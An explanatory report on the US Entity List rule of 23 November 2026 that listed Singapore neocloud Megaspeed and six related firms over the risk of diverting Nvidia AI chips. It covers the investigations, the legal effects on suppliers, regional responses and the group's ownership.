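# The six companies added to the US Entity List with Megaspeed in November 2026

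## Megaspeed and the investigation that led to the listing

On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. (Megaspeed), a Singapore company that rents out computing power, and six other companies to its Entity List. The six are Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand). Nobody may supply goods covered by US export rules to the foreign parties on this list without a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, cited a significant risk of diversion, meaning that controlled goods would go to an unauthorised user, place or use. The goods at issue are AI processors from the American chip company Nvidia.

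The other six companies are listed together because of Megaspeed. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) describes Swiftdata as Megaspeed's parent and four of the others as Megaspeed's subsidiaries, though MSFusion denies that Megaspeed owns it. BIS lists PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although "PT" marks an Indonesian limited company. Apex belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

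### Business, history and finances

Megaspeed is a neocloud. It puts Nvidia chips in data centres and rents access to them to customers who prefer not to buy chips or cannot. In a profile published by AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), Reuters reported that the company advertised access to two Nvidia products, the GB200 NVL72 and the HGX H100. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack-scale system, a cabinet of 72 linked processors that Nvidia sells and counts as one computer. The HGX H100 is a much smaller unit with up to eight processors of an older generation.

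Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) describes 7Road International as a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. The company took its present name in March 2023, and ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. In November 2023, ownership passed to Swiftdata, which was about a month old. Megaspeed had no revenue that year. Also in November, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner for the Asia-Pacific region, according to a letter on Megaspeed's website that Reuters cites in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

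Megaspeed's assets grew roughly ninetyfold, from US$33 million in 2023 to about US$3 billion in 2024, according to company filings reported by AsiaOne. Revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, and the after-tax loss grew from about $21,000 to US$20 million. Yet the company spent only US$844,555 in cash on investing in 2024. It is hard to see how it could have acquired so many assets with that sum unless suppliers' credit or customers' money paid for nearly all of them.

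By Bloomberg's customs-based count, which Liang relays, Megaspeed imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, making it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. It imported through affiliates, so a restriction on the Singapore company alone would have missed much of the business. On 1 December 2026, Reuters described 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 (the Reuters records). In AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), Reuters puts the contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware at US$13.3 billion. Because that figure totals contracts rather than imports, it does not correct Bloomberg's.

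Before the listing, Megaspeed had already lost business because of the investigation. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended Megaspeed's contract at its Malaysian site and gave the 68.4 megawatts of power capacity to another cloud provider, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

### US chip controls and two ways round them

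Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, and Chinese manufacturers have struggled to make equivalents in quantity. American officials therefore reason that whoever controls the supply of chips can slow the training of such models. Their concerns are largely military. In 2023 the United States blacklisted Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, over concerns that it was acquiring American technology to help modernise China's armed forces.

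The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules that decide which items need a licence, for whom and for what use. They still apply to a server with Nvidia chips after it has left American hands. Sending the server from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and a re-export to China needs a licence just as a direct sale would. In 2023 the US government also tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies acquire through operations abroad. Ownership therefore matters in this case. Without a licence, a supplier could generally ship to a Singaporean-owned company in Malaysia but not to a Chinese-owned one there. Thairath Online reports that Nvidia insists Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China.

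A Chinese user could still try to get the chips by having the hardware shipped on from a third country. For example, a company in Malaysia buys the servers openly, customs records their arrival, and someone later sends them to China without a licence. This smuggling is difficult to detect from a distance because the import records look the same whether the servers stay or leave, so someone has to go to the data centre and count them.

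Remote access lets a Chinese company use chips abroad without smuggling them into China. The chips stay in a foreign data centre, and the customer's engineers upload their data and code over a network, run the job, and download the finished model. American rules did not fully cover this arrangement until BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access on 19 November 2026 (the 19 November rule), four days before the listing. For almost all of the period under investigation, a Chinese company could often rent time on a Megaspeed machine in Malaysia without anyone breaking the law. Evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers is therefore only weak evidence of a crime, and evidence that its machines had gone missing would be stronger.

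### The US investigation

The fullest official account is a few paragraphs in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated 17 November. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted semiconductors, and in 2024 it opened an investigation into Megaspeed for possible export control violations. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officials, interviewed the chief executive and carried out an end-use check, which is an inspection to see whether exported goods are where they should be and are being used as the buyer declared. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

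The two departments did not disclose what the agents found in June. They promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announced no charges against it. They also mentioned seventeen defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations, without connecting any of them to Megaspeed.

Eight days earlier, The New York Times had published a messier account of the handover, which is summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official over them, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the matter by the book. Some officials nonetheless thought the contact broke procedure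 and might taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The Times relied on unnamed sources for much of this account. In their joint statement, the departments complained of inaccurate reporting but did not specify which reports they meant or explain the change of lead.

Congress seems to have known little about the investigation. On 13 October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). The department later said its investigation had begun in 2024. Cheong cites a Financial Times report from November 2026 that US authorities had considered blacklisting Megaspeed over possible diversion and had put off the decision.

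Nvidia's break with Megaspeed is less clear than the single line in the joint statement suggests. An Nvidia spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the ban still stands, except for parts and replacement components that Commerce has since allowed. Yet *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. The two statements are compatible if Nvidia stopped selling voluntarily, but the one to Bloomberg does not sound like it came from a company that had stopped five months earlier.

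Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia's "no sell" decision in June. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about US$787 million, in November 2025. The records do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because many buyers get its chips through server makers, one of which may have made the sale. The chips are less likely to have been old stock, because the GB300 only began to reach customers around the middle of 2025. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

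### Singapore's investigation, and whether anyone faces charges

Singapore has been running its own inquiry into a different offence since February 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police and customs officers suspect that several companies, including Megaspeed, made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, and police want to know whether they then went somewhere other than where the buyers had declared. If they did, someone may have committed fraud under Singapore law, regardless of US export rules.

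The US departments call the June 2025 inspection an "enforcement action" that they carried out with Singaporean officials. The ministry calls it a voluntary check, dates it to 24 June, and says this was how Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed. Singapore says cooperation has been poor since then. Its police wanted information about Supermicro, an American server supplier, and found the company of limited help. They raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since that September, with little result.

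On the day of the check, Singapore police also interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang (also known as Huang Le), and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. However, they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they issued a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), became public in October 2026 and led him to resign in November, but he returned to the job eleven days later. Reports that she worked for Chinese intelligence and helped to smuggle chips remain unverified. Reuters could not confirm them, and China calls them a smear.

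Nobody has publicly charged Megaspeed in either country. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November, and two days after the listing a Reuters explainer published by AsiaOne said that no one had found Megaspeed in breach of the rules. The American inquiry was still active in December. According to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, Nvidia had received a subpoena but was not the focus of the case, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that prosecutors had no evidence that it had committed a crime.

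Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and six individuals remains open. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began, which may be one reason it has moved slowly. Singapore prosecutors have also brought server-fraud charges against four people and four companies, but Reuters describes the case against the four people as unrelated to Megaspeed. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) dates the first three of those prosecutions to 27 February 2025 and the fourth to 2 April 2026, and reports that police have seized or blocked dealings in more than $56 million of assets.

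### Megaspeed's answer

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its main defence is a statement of 23 December 2025 responding to a Bloomberg investigation. The company still stood by that statement when China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) appeared in November 2026. The statement said that BIS, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed the company over six months, and that these investigations had confirmed there was "no evidence of any violations". Megaspeed also said it might sue Bloomberg.

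Two of those three supposed confirmations have not held up. MITI announced on 13 November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that it was working with Malaysian customs to find out whether the two companies had re-exported imported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and a criminal investigation followed, which does not normally happen after a clean inspection. The third, Nvidia, does back Megaspeed's version and has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", but it sold the chips and has its own reasons to want them accounted for.

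Megaspeed gave a more concrete reply on 12 November 2026, when Tan Yong Pong, who signed as chairman and chief executive, announced that the company had hired a US law firm to review its compliance with American export controls and make a full inventory of its graphics processing units, the chips at issue. He added that Megaspeed had cooperated with BIS inspections and would cooperate with other US authorities. An honest inventory, checked against purchase records, would do much to establish whether processors had been smuggled to China, because it would show which ones were still in Malaysia. However, it would not show who had used them over a network. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List eleven days after the announcement, and the company did not respond when The Straits Times and Reuters asked for comment.

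## What the 23 November rule says and does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule that listed the seven companies (the 23 November rule) at 4.15 p.m. Washington time on 23 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of regulations, published it on 25 November as document 2026-23999. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), found no press release about the rule on BIS's announcements page as of the morning of 25 November, Tokyo time.

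Before this rule, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for more than a year. The Washington research institute CSIS, in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), dates the gap from October 2025 and warns that it weakens the list, because buyers of restricted goods keep switching to new intermediaries. 日本時事新聞 found only two earlier Entity List rules for 2026, both dated 24 August, and both shortened the list. BIS named Megaspeed's owner and several related companies together, which made it harder for the business to continue under another name, though it left some affiliates off.

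### The seven entries

BIS sorts the Entity List by country. The entries in the table follow 日本時事新聞's report of the rule. "Sdn. Bhd." marks a Malaysian private limited company, and "Pte. Ltd." marks a Singaporean one.

| Country heading | Company | Other names in the entry | Addresses in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | None | Four, in Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur, Iskandar Puteri and Kota Tinggi; one of them is unit B0341 in Block B of Eko Galleria, Johor |
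| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | None | Three: unit B0342 in Block B of Eko Galleria, Johor; Klang, Selangor; Johor Bahru |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd. | Speedmatrix | The same three as PT Megaspeed International |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Apex | Two versions of an address on Bras Basah Road |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Megaspeed; Megaspeed International; 7Road International; 7Road International Pte. Ltd. | Three, on Beach Road and Collyer Quay |
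| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | None | Three, on Sin Ming Lane and Venture Drive |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | 7Road International; 7Road International Pte. Ltd. | Pathum Wan district, Bangkok |

Some reports have miscounted these companies. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes them as an Alibaba subsidiary (Apex) and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed. The total is seven only if those six include Megaspeed itself. The rule added Megaspeed, Apex and five others: Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International (PT Megaspeed) and Megaspeed (Thailand).

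Sources also disagree about where the companies are based. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) places them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, but the rule lists none under Indonesia. The error probably comes from the "PT" in PT Megaspeed's name, which is a prefix for Indonesian companies. BIS lists PT Megaspeed under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian.

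### What the addresses can show

BIS did not describe how the seven companies are related, so the only evidence of this in the rule is their addresses and aliases. The strongest overlap is between PT Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, which share all three of their addresses. One shared address would mean little, because a firm of company secretaries may let many unrelated clients use its office as their registered address. Three shared addresses are harder to explain that way, especially when one is in Klang, in a different state from the other two. The match suggests that the two companies are a single operation under two names.

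The overlap may only mean that BIS officials knew of no separate premises for PT Megaspeed and listed Speedmatrix's instead. BIS has not published the sources for its table, and the entries would look the same if PT Megaspeed, an Indonesian company, had no Malaysian office of its own. The overlap is therefore good evidence that BIS thinks the two companies operate together, but weaker evidence that they do.

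The evidence linking MSFusion to Megaspeed is weaker. MSFusion's unit at Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in Johor, is B0341, and PT Megaspeed and Speedmatrix share B0342. Neighbouring companies are often unrelated, but it would be quite a coincidence for two independent companies in the same trade to take adjoining units and then appear in the same US rule. A lease showing who rented and paid for each unit would be much better evidence than the unit numbers. Even a common tenant would not prove that Megaspeed owns MSFusion, since companies can share an office, staff or a supplier without having the same owner.

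Megaspeed used the name 7Road International until 2023, and BIS also lists that name as an alias of Megaspeed (Thailand). One version of the alias ends in "Pte. Ltd.", a Singaporean form that a company registered in Thailand would not normally have. BIS may have copied the parent's old name into the Thai entry, or the Thai company may have traded under it. Either way, the alias connects the two businesses but does not prove that the Thai company bought any chips.

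A company may not do any work at its listed address. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address at Midview City, on Sin Ming Lane, found an interior design firm occupying it (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Swiftdata had moved its registration there in April from an office building in Jurong East, the district where Venture Drive is. BIS lists both streets, so it may simply have taken Swiftdata's present and former addresses from Singapore's company register. The office addresses also don't show where the servers are.

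### The legal ground

BIS may list a foreign party if specific facts that it can state give it reasonable cause to believe that the party's activities have harmed US national security or foreign policy interests, are harming them, or pose a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower bar than a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed a particular offence.

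BIS's stated reason for listing the seven companies was a significant risk of their "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). That wording covers a company that may already be diverting chips as well as one that might start, and BIS did not specify which it meant for any of the seven.

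In the passage of the filing that Liang quotes, BIS also wrote that the US government had determined the companies to be "acting contrary" to American security or foreign policy interests. BIS uses this standard wording to introduce additions to the list, though on its own it sounds like a finding of misconduct. The reason specific to these companies is the one about risk.

BIS was more specific in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the October 2025 rule that preceded the long gap, where it cited information that companies divert goods to Iran. In the 23 November rule, it described no shipment, named no recipient and identified no diverted chip. It also gave the same reason for listing all seven companies, without distinguishing a buyer of servers from a holding company or a source of finance.

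The stated reason also does not mention China. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) reports that BIS linked the companies to efforts to divert Nvidia chips to China. That fairly describes the wider investigation but goes beyond the reason BIS gave. "Unauthorised" users could include a Chinese company or a prohibited buyer elsewhere.

BIS may have said so little because it had only warning signs, such as opaque ownership and purchases that the companies could not account for. Or it may have had direct evidence of diversion and kept it out of a public document while the Justice Department pursued its criminal case. The rule does not show which is true, so it does not establish either that smuggling took place or that BIS found none.

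### What suppliers now have to do

The listing restricts the supply to Megaspeed of every item subject to the EAR, including software, technical information and ordinary equipment as well as chips, though a supplier can still apply for a licence. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes the listing as barring Megaspeed from American semiconductors, which overstates how strict the restriction is and understates how much it covers.

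If an American-made network switch needs no licence for Malaysia, its maker could ship it to Speedmatrix before 23 November 2026 without applying for one. Now the maker has to apply to BIS, which will review the application under a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Most licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without an application, are no longer available.

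The maker cannot avoid the licence requirement by selling through a dealer. A dealer in Taiwan that sends the same switch on to Speedmatrix is re-exporting it and needs a licence. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur that already has the switch in a warehouse and hands it over in Johor also needs one, because the requirement covers transfers within a country. These two cases are especially important for Megaspeed's business because much of the hardware in the region comes from server makers and distributors rather than directly from the United States.

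BIS made an exception for goods already in transit. If the switch was aboard a ship or aircraft on 23 November under an actual order, it can still go to Speedmatrix on the old terms, provided it is delivered by 23 December 2026. If it was still in the warehouse that day, the new requirement applies, even if Speedmatrix had ordered and paid for it months earlier.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the 19 November rule, had already introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, although BIS judges those applications case by case. For Nvidia's best processors, the listing mainly adds the presumption of denial and a restriction that applies to the company instead of the country. For everything else, it adds the licence requirement itself.

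The listing controls what others supply to the seven companies. It does not take away or switch off the servers they already have, and it does not by itself forbid customers to rent computing time on them. Those servers may become difficult to keep running, though. Liang points out that listed companies can struggle to get spare parts from the United States, and a large cluster of processors needs replacements regularly. Nvidia had said that Commerce was allowing it to supply Megaspeed with parts. Nvidia now needs a licence for those too, unless the earlier permission was itself a licence that is still valid.

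Many suppliers will probably avoid the listed companies even where the law allows trade. BIS treats dealings "of any nature" with a listed company as a red flag, a sign that a business should check who it is really serving, and recommends caution. Suppliers have reason to follow that advice, because six of the seven US export enforcement actions that CSIS had counted in 2026 by the time of its analysis arose from Entity List violations.

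### Who decides, and how a company gets off the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote without hearing from it first, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS put the decision into effect without publishing a proposal or inviting comments. The seven companies therefore had no formal opportunity to object before 23 November.

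A listed company can ask BIS in writing to remove or change its entry, under section 744.16(e) of the EAR. BIS estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) that preparing such a request takes 15 hours, which is hardly enough time for a serious legal argument. The bigger obstacle is that the committee must agree unanimously to remove or modify an entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list after the others have changed their minds.

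Contesting the listings is also difficult in practice because BIS has published its conclusion without the facts behind it. Megaspeed could offer the inventory of processors that its law firm is preparing. MSFusion's denial that Megaspeed owns it would help less, because BIS gave diversion as its ground, not ownership, and an independent company can divert chips too. Alibaba has said it will use all legal avenues on behalf of Apex, which could mean a removal request, a lawsuit or both.

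日本時事新聞 reports that one of the two rules of 24 August 2026 removed a Turkish company from the list, and the other deleted two addresses from the entry of a company in Hong Kong. As the Hong Kong case shows, a company can get BIS to correct its entry and still remain on the list.

### Affiliates outside the rule

BIS did not name Megaspeed's affiliates in the United States and Australia. The American affiliate's omission follows from the law, which provides for a list of foreign persons. A sale from one company to another inside the United States is also not an export. The American affiliate would still need a licence to send equipment to Speedmatrix, like any other exporter.

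The Australian affiliate is a more obvious gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have listed it, and Australia is not one of the five countries in the 19 November rule. As far as the Entity List is concerned, a supplier may still ship to that affiliate, but the extra licence requirements apply if any of the seven listed companies is a party to the transaction. A supplier could not avoid them by putting the affiliate's name on the invoice for servers sent to Australia for Megaspeed.

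BIS has written a rule that would close much of this gap, but it is not in force. The "affiliates rule" of 30 September 2025 would automatically extend a listed company's licence requirements to any company in which it owns at least 50 per cent. The rule counts both direct and indirect holdings, and adds together those of different listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For example, if Megaspeed owned 30 per cent of a company and Swiftdata owned 25 per cent, the rule would cover that company.

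The affiliates rule operated for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. Shortly before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule was therefore not in force when BIS listed the seven companies, and naming each one was the only way to cover them all through the Entity List. If the suspension ends in January, suppliers will have to treat the Australian affiliate as if it were listed, provided the listed companies together own at least half of it.

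Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would extend a listing only to companies that the listed company owns. Alibaba owns Apex, so the listing of Apex would not extend to Alibaba or its other subsidiaries. To restrict a company that shares an office or customers with Megaspeed but has different owners, BIS would still have to list it by name.

### Malaysia's and Singapore's responses

Malaysia responded the day after the filing. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which works under MITI, announced that it would tell every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them any services. Reports differ on how binding this is. Malaysiakini's headline calls it an order, while Faisal describes it as advice. MITI said Malaysia would not let itself become "a conduit to circumvent export controls".

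Malaysia's notice may hurt companies that rent out computing power sooner than the US listing does. A Malaysian landlord that supplies only floor space, electricity and cooling is not supplying American goods, so it could keep housing Speedmatrix's servers without a licence from BIS. Malaysia's notice targets that arrangement. If the operators comply, the companies will have to find somewhere else for their machines. They cannot easily sell them either, because the 19 November rule also requires a licence to transfer advanced chips within Malaysia.

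Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, said at a news conference in Canberra on 24 November that the investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and that Singapore was still in talks with the American authorities. In the remarks that Bot Mutiny relays from CNBC, he said the government did not want Singapore "used and abused" by companies to get round American export controls, but he gave local businesses no instruction like Malaysia's. That is consistent with Singapore's position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

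## Swiftdata, the Singapore company that owns Megaspeed

Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. owns all 10 million shares of Megaspeed, according to records Liang consulted from Singapore's company registry, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA). Swiftdata was set up in October 2023, weeks before it acquired the shares. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) lists seven Megaspeed subsidiaries in five overseas markets, based on Megaspeed's 2024 accounts. Whoever controls Swiftdata therefore controls the whole group, at least on paper.

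It is unclear whether Swiftdata does anything besides own Megaspeed. Its registered main activity is "hosting services by non-data centres", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, and Megaspeed's is the same. Companies choose these descriptions themselves. Singapore has a separate category for holding companies, so whoever filled in Swiftdata's form may have expected it to do business of its own, or may have copied Megaspeed's entry. Accounts showing whether Swiftdata has revenue or staff would answer the question.

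### One director and one secretary

Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean also known as James Tan, is the sole director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed. (Reuters spells his name Tan Yong Peng.) He became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. The companies also share a secretary, the officer who keeps a company's statutory records. Singapore law does not let a sole director also be secretary, so a company needs at least two officers. Having only two is normal for a small holding company but stranger for Megaspeed, which has billions of dollars of assets.

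Tan is the sole director of both companies, so Swiftdata has no separate board to check what Megaspeed does. If Megaspeed needed its parent's consent to something, Tan would decide for both companies. Swiftdata's shareholders can normally replace him, however.

Singapore also requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there, and foreign owners often hire a local nominee to meet the rule. Neither Liang nor Reuters reports that Tan is a nominee. He signed Megaspeed's statement of 12 November 2026 as chairman and chief executive, which a nominee wouldn't normally do, but his signature doesn't show who makes the decisions.

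His whereabouts are unclear too. A family member told The Straits Times in 2025 that he was believed to be in China, according to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed, once led by Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026). When the newspaper asked again on 10 November 2026, the relative declined to say whether the two had been in contact since. The Megaspeed statement came out two days later. Cheong notes that the newspaper's earlier attempts to reach him had failed.

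### Three owners in nine months

Megaspeed had three owners in 2023. At the start of the year it was called 7Road International and was part of a Chinese gaming business with ties to state-backed investors. In March it took its present name and passed to Huang Le Limited, owned by Alice Huang, who became director and managing director. In November her company transferred all 10 million shares to Swiftdata, and she gave up both posts.

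That ended her recorded connection with Megaspeed. But the US Commerce and Justice Departments describe her as still its chief executive nineteen months later, when American agents interviewed her in June 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that Megaspeed has said she left in August 2025. So ACRA's list of officers was a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed during most of its rapid growth.

This may be ordinary, since people who sell a company often stay on to manage it, and a chief executive does not have to be a director. But she could also have kept an interest in Megaspeed through Swiftdata, in which case the sale changed little except the registered owner. Neither Liang nor AsiaOne reports evidence that she owns any of Swiftdata, and her staying on is not enough to show that she does.

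The transfer in March 2023 took Megaspeed out of the gaming group's direct ownership, and the one in November made Swiftdata, a Singapore company, its owner. The transfers do not prove that the earlier investors left for good, because one of them could have bought into Swiftdata. Megaspeed's past Chinese ownership does not prove that it is still Chinese-owned, either.

### What Swiftdata paid and who owns it

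Liang and AsiaOne give the date of the November transfer but not the price. Megaspeed's accounts allow a rough guess at what the shares were worth. At the end of 2023, the company had assets of US$32.9 million and liabilities of US$22.9 million, leaving US$10 million in shareholders' equity. Its cash-flow statement for that year also includes US$10 million from financing. The simplest explanation is that somebody put in about US$1 for each of the 10 million shares during 2023.

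If that money was already in the company by November, a buyer paying book value would have owed Huang Le Limited about US$10 million. Swiftdata was only weeks old and would have had to get the money from someone else. It may have paid far less, or nothing, if the same people were on both sides of the sale. Or Swiftdata itself may have supplied the US$10 million after taking over. The year-end accounts don't show which of these happened, but a share-transfer agreement and a bank record would.

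The owner's investment was tiny compared with the loss and liabilities that followed. The 2024 loss alone was enough to wipe it out twice over unless the owner put in more, and liabilities rose to almost US$3 billion, about the same as assets. Finding out who owns Swiftdata would show who has the right to control Megaspeed, but not who paid for the servers.

Liang and Reuters name Swiftdata's director and secretary but not its shareholders or ultimate owner. Private companies in Singapore have to give ACRA their shareholders' names, and anyone can buy an extract from the register, but a registered shareholder may be holding the shares for somebody else. Companies must also report the people who really control them. Only government agencies can see that register, so Singapore's police can probably find out more about Swiftdata's owner than a journalist can.

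Nvidia has insisted that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. This is literally true whoever owns Swiftdata, because Megaspeed's only shareholder is Swiftdata itself, a Singapore company. The claim addresses the concern about Chinese ownership only if Nvidia also looked at who owns Swiftdata.

Swiftdata's ownership matters under the 2023 US chip rules. Whether a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a country such as Malaysia depends on where the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. If a company based in Shenzhen owned Swiftdata, a supplier would have needed a licence to send Nvidia's best processors to a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. Selling without one could have been a violation even if every processor stayed in Malaysia.

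If one person in China owned Swiftdata directly, Swiftdata would itself be the ultimate parent company, because a person is not a company. The question would then be where Swiftdata has its headquarters. It is registered in Singapore but has no visible office there, and registration alone may not settle the question if the people running it work somewhere else.

### The registered addresses

Swiftdata's registered address is a unit at Midview City, a business complex on Sin Ming Lane. When Liang visited on 11 November 2026, nobody answered the doorbell, and other tenants said an interior design firm used the unit. Those on the same floor had never come across anyone from Swiftdata.

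The design firm's co-founder said he leased the unit directly from Midview City, had worked there for more than four years and was its only occupier. "I do not know Swiftdata, Megaspeed or any of their affiliates," he told Liang. He thought someone must have used the address without the firm's knowledge. The complex's manager would not discuss Swiftdata's tenancy, citing Singapore's data protection law.

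Swiftdata and the design firm have one link, a shared company secretary, who is also secretary to a holding company registered at the same unit. Secretaries often act for many unrelated clients, so one client's address may have ended up on another's filing, by mistake or for convenience, which would fit the co-founder's account. The shared secretary is not evidence that the design firm had anything to do with Megaspeed or with chips.

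In October 2025, The Straits Times visited the Jurong East office building that was Swiftdata's registered address until April 2026. It found a professional services firm there, but not Swiftdata.

Neither location appears in Megaspeed's entry on the Entity List. Swiftdata and Megaspeed share officers but, judging by the rule, have different addresses.

Cheong and Liang report that Megaspeed's office, in the Ocean Financial Centre on Collyer Quay, also showed no sign of activity when The Straits Times visited in October 2025. This is more significant than Swiftdata's empty unit because Megaspeed is supposed to be running a business worth billions of dollars. However, its engineers could be working from the data centres in Malaysia, and cloud companies don't need much of a head office.

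A Singapore company must keep its registered office open to the public for part of each business day, but the office is mainly for official letters, and the company can do its real work elsewhere. If Swiftdata used the unit without permission, it may have broken Singapore's rules on company filings, but that would not show where any processors went. The doubt over its address does make Swiftdata harder to question. Neither The Straits Times nor Reuters could reach the company, and the statement Tan signed on 12 November was Megaspeed's, not Swiftdata's.

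The listing could lead American suppliers to query orders from the design firm, even though BIS has not listed the firm itself. Exporters commonly check customers' addresses as well as their names against the Entity List, and BIS treats an address shared with a listed company as a reason for caution.

### Why BIS may have listed a company that handled no chips

BIS did not describe what role Swiftdata might play in any diversion. Neither Liang's article on Swiftdata nor Reuters' profile of Megaspeed mentions Swiftdata buying, importing or hosting chips.

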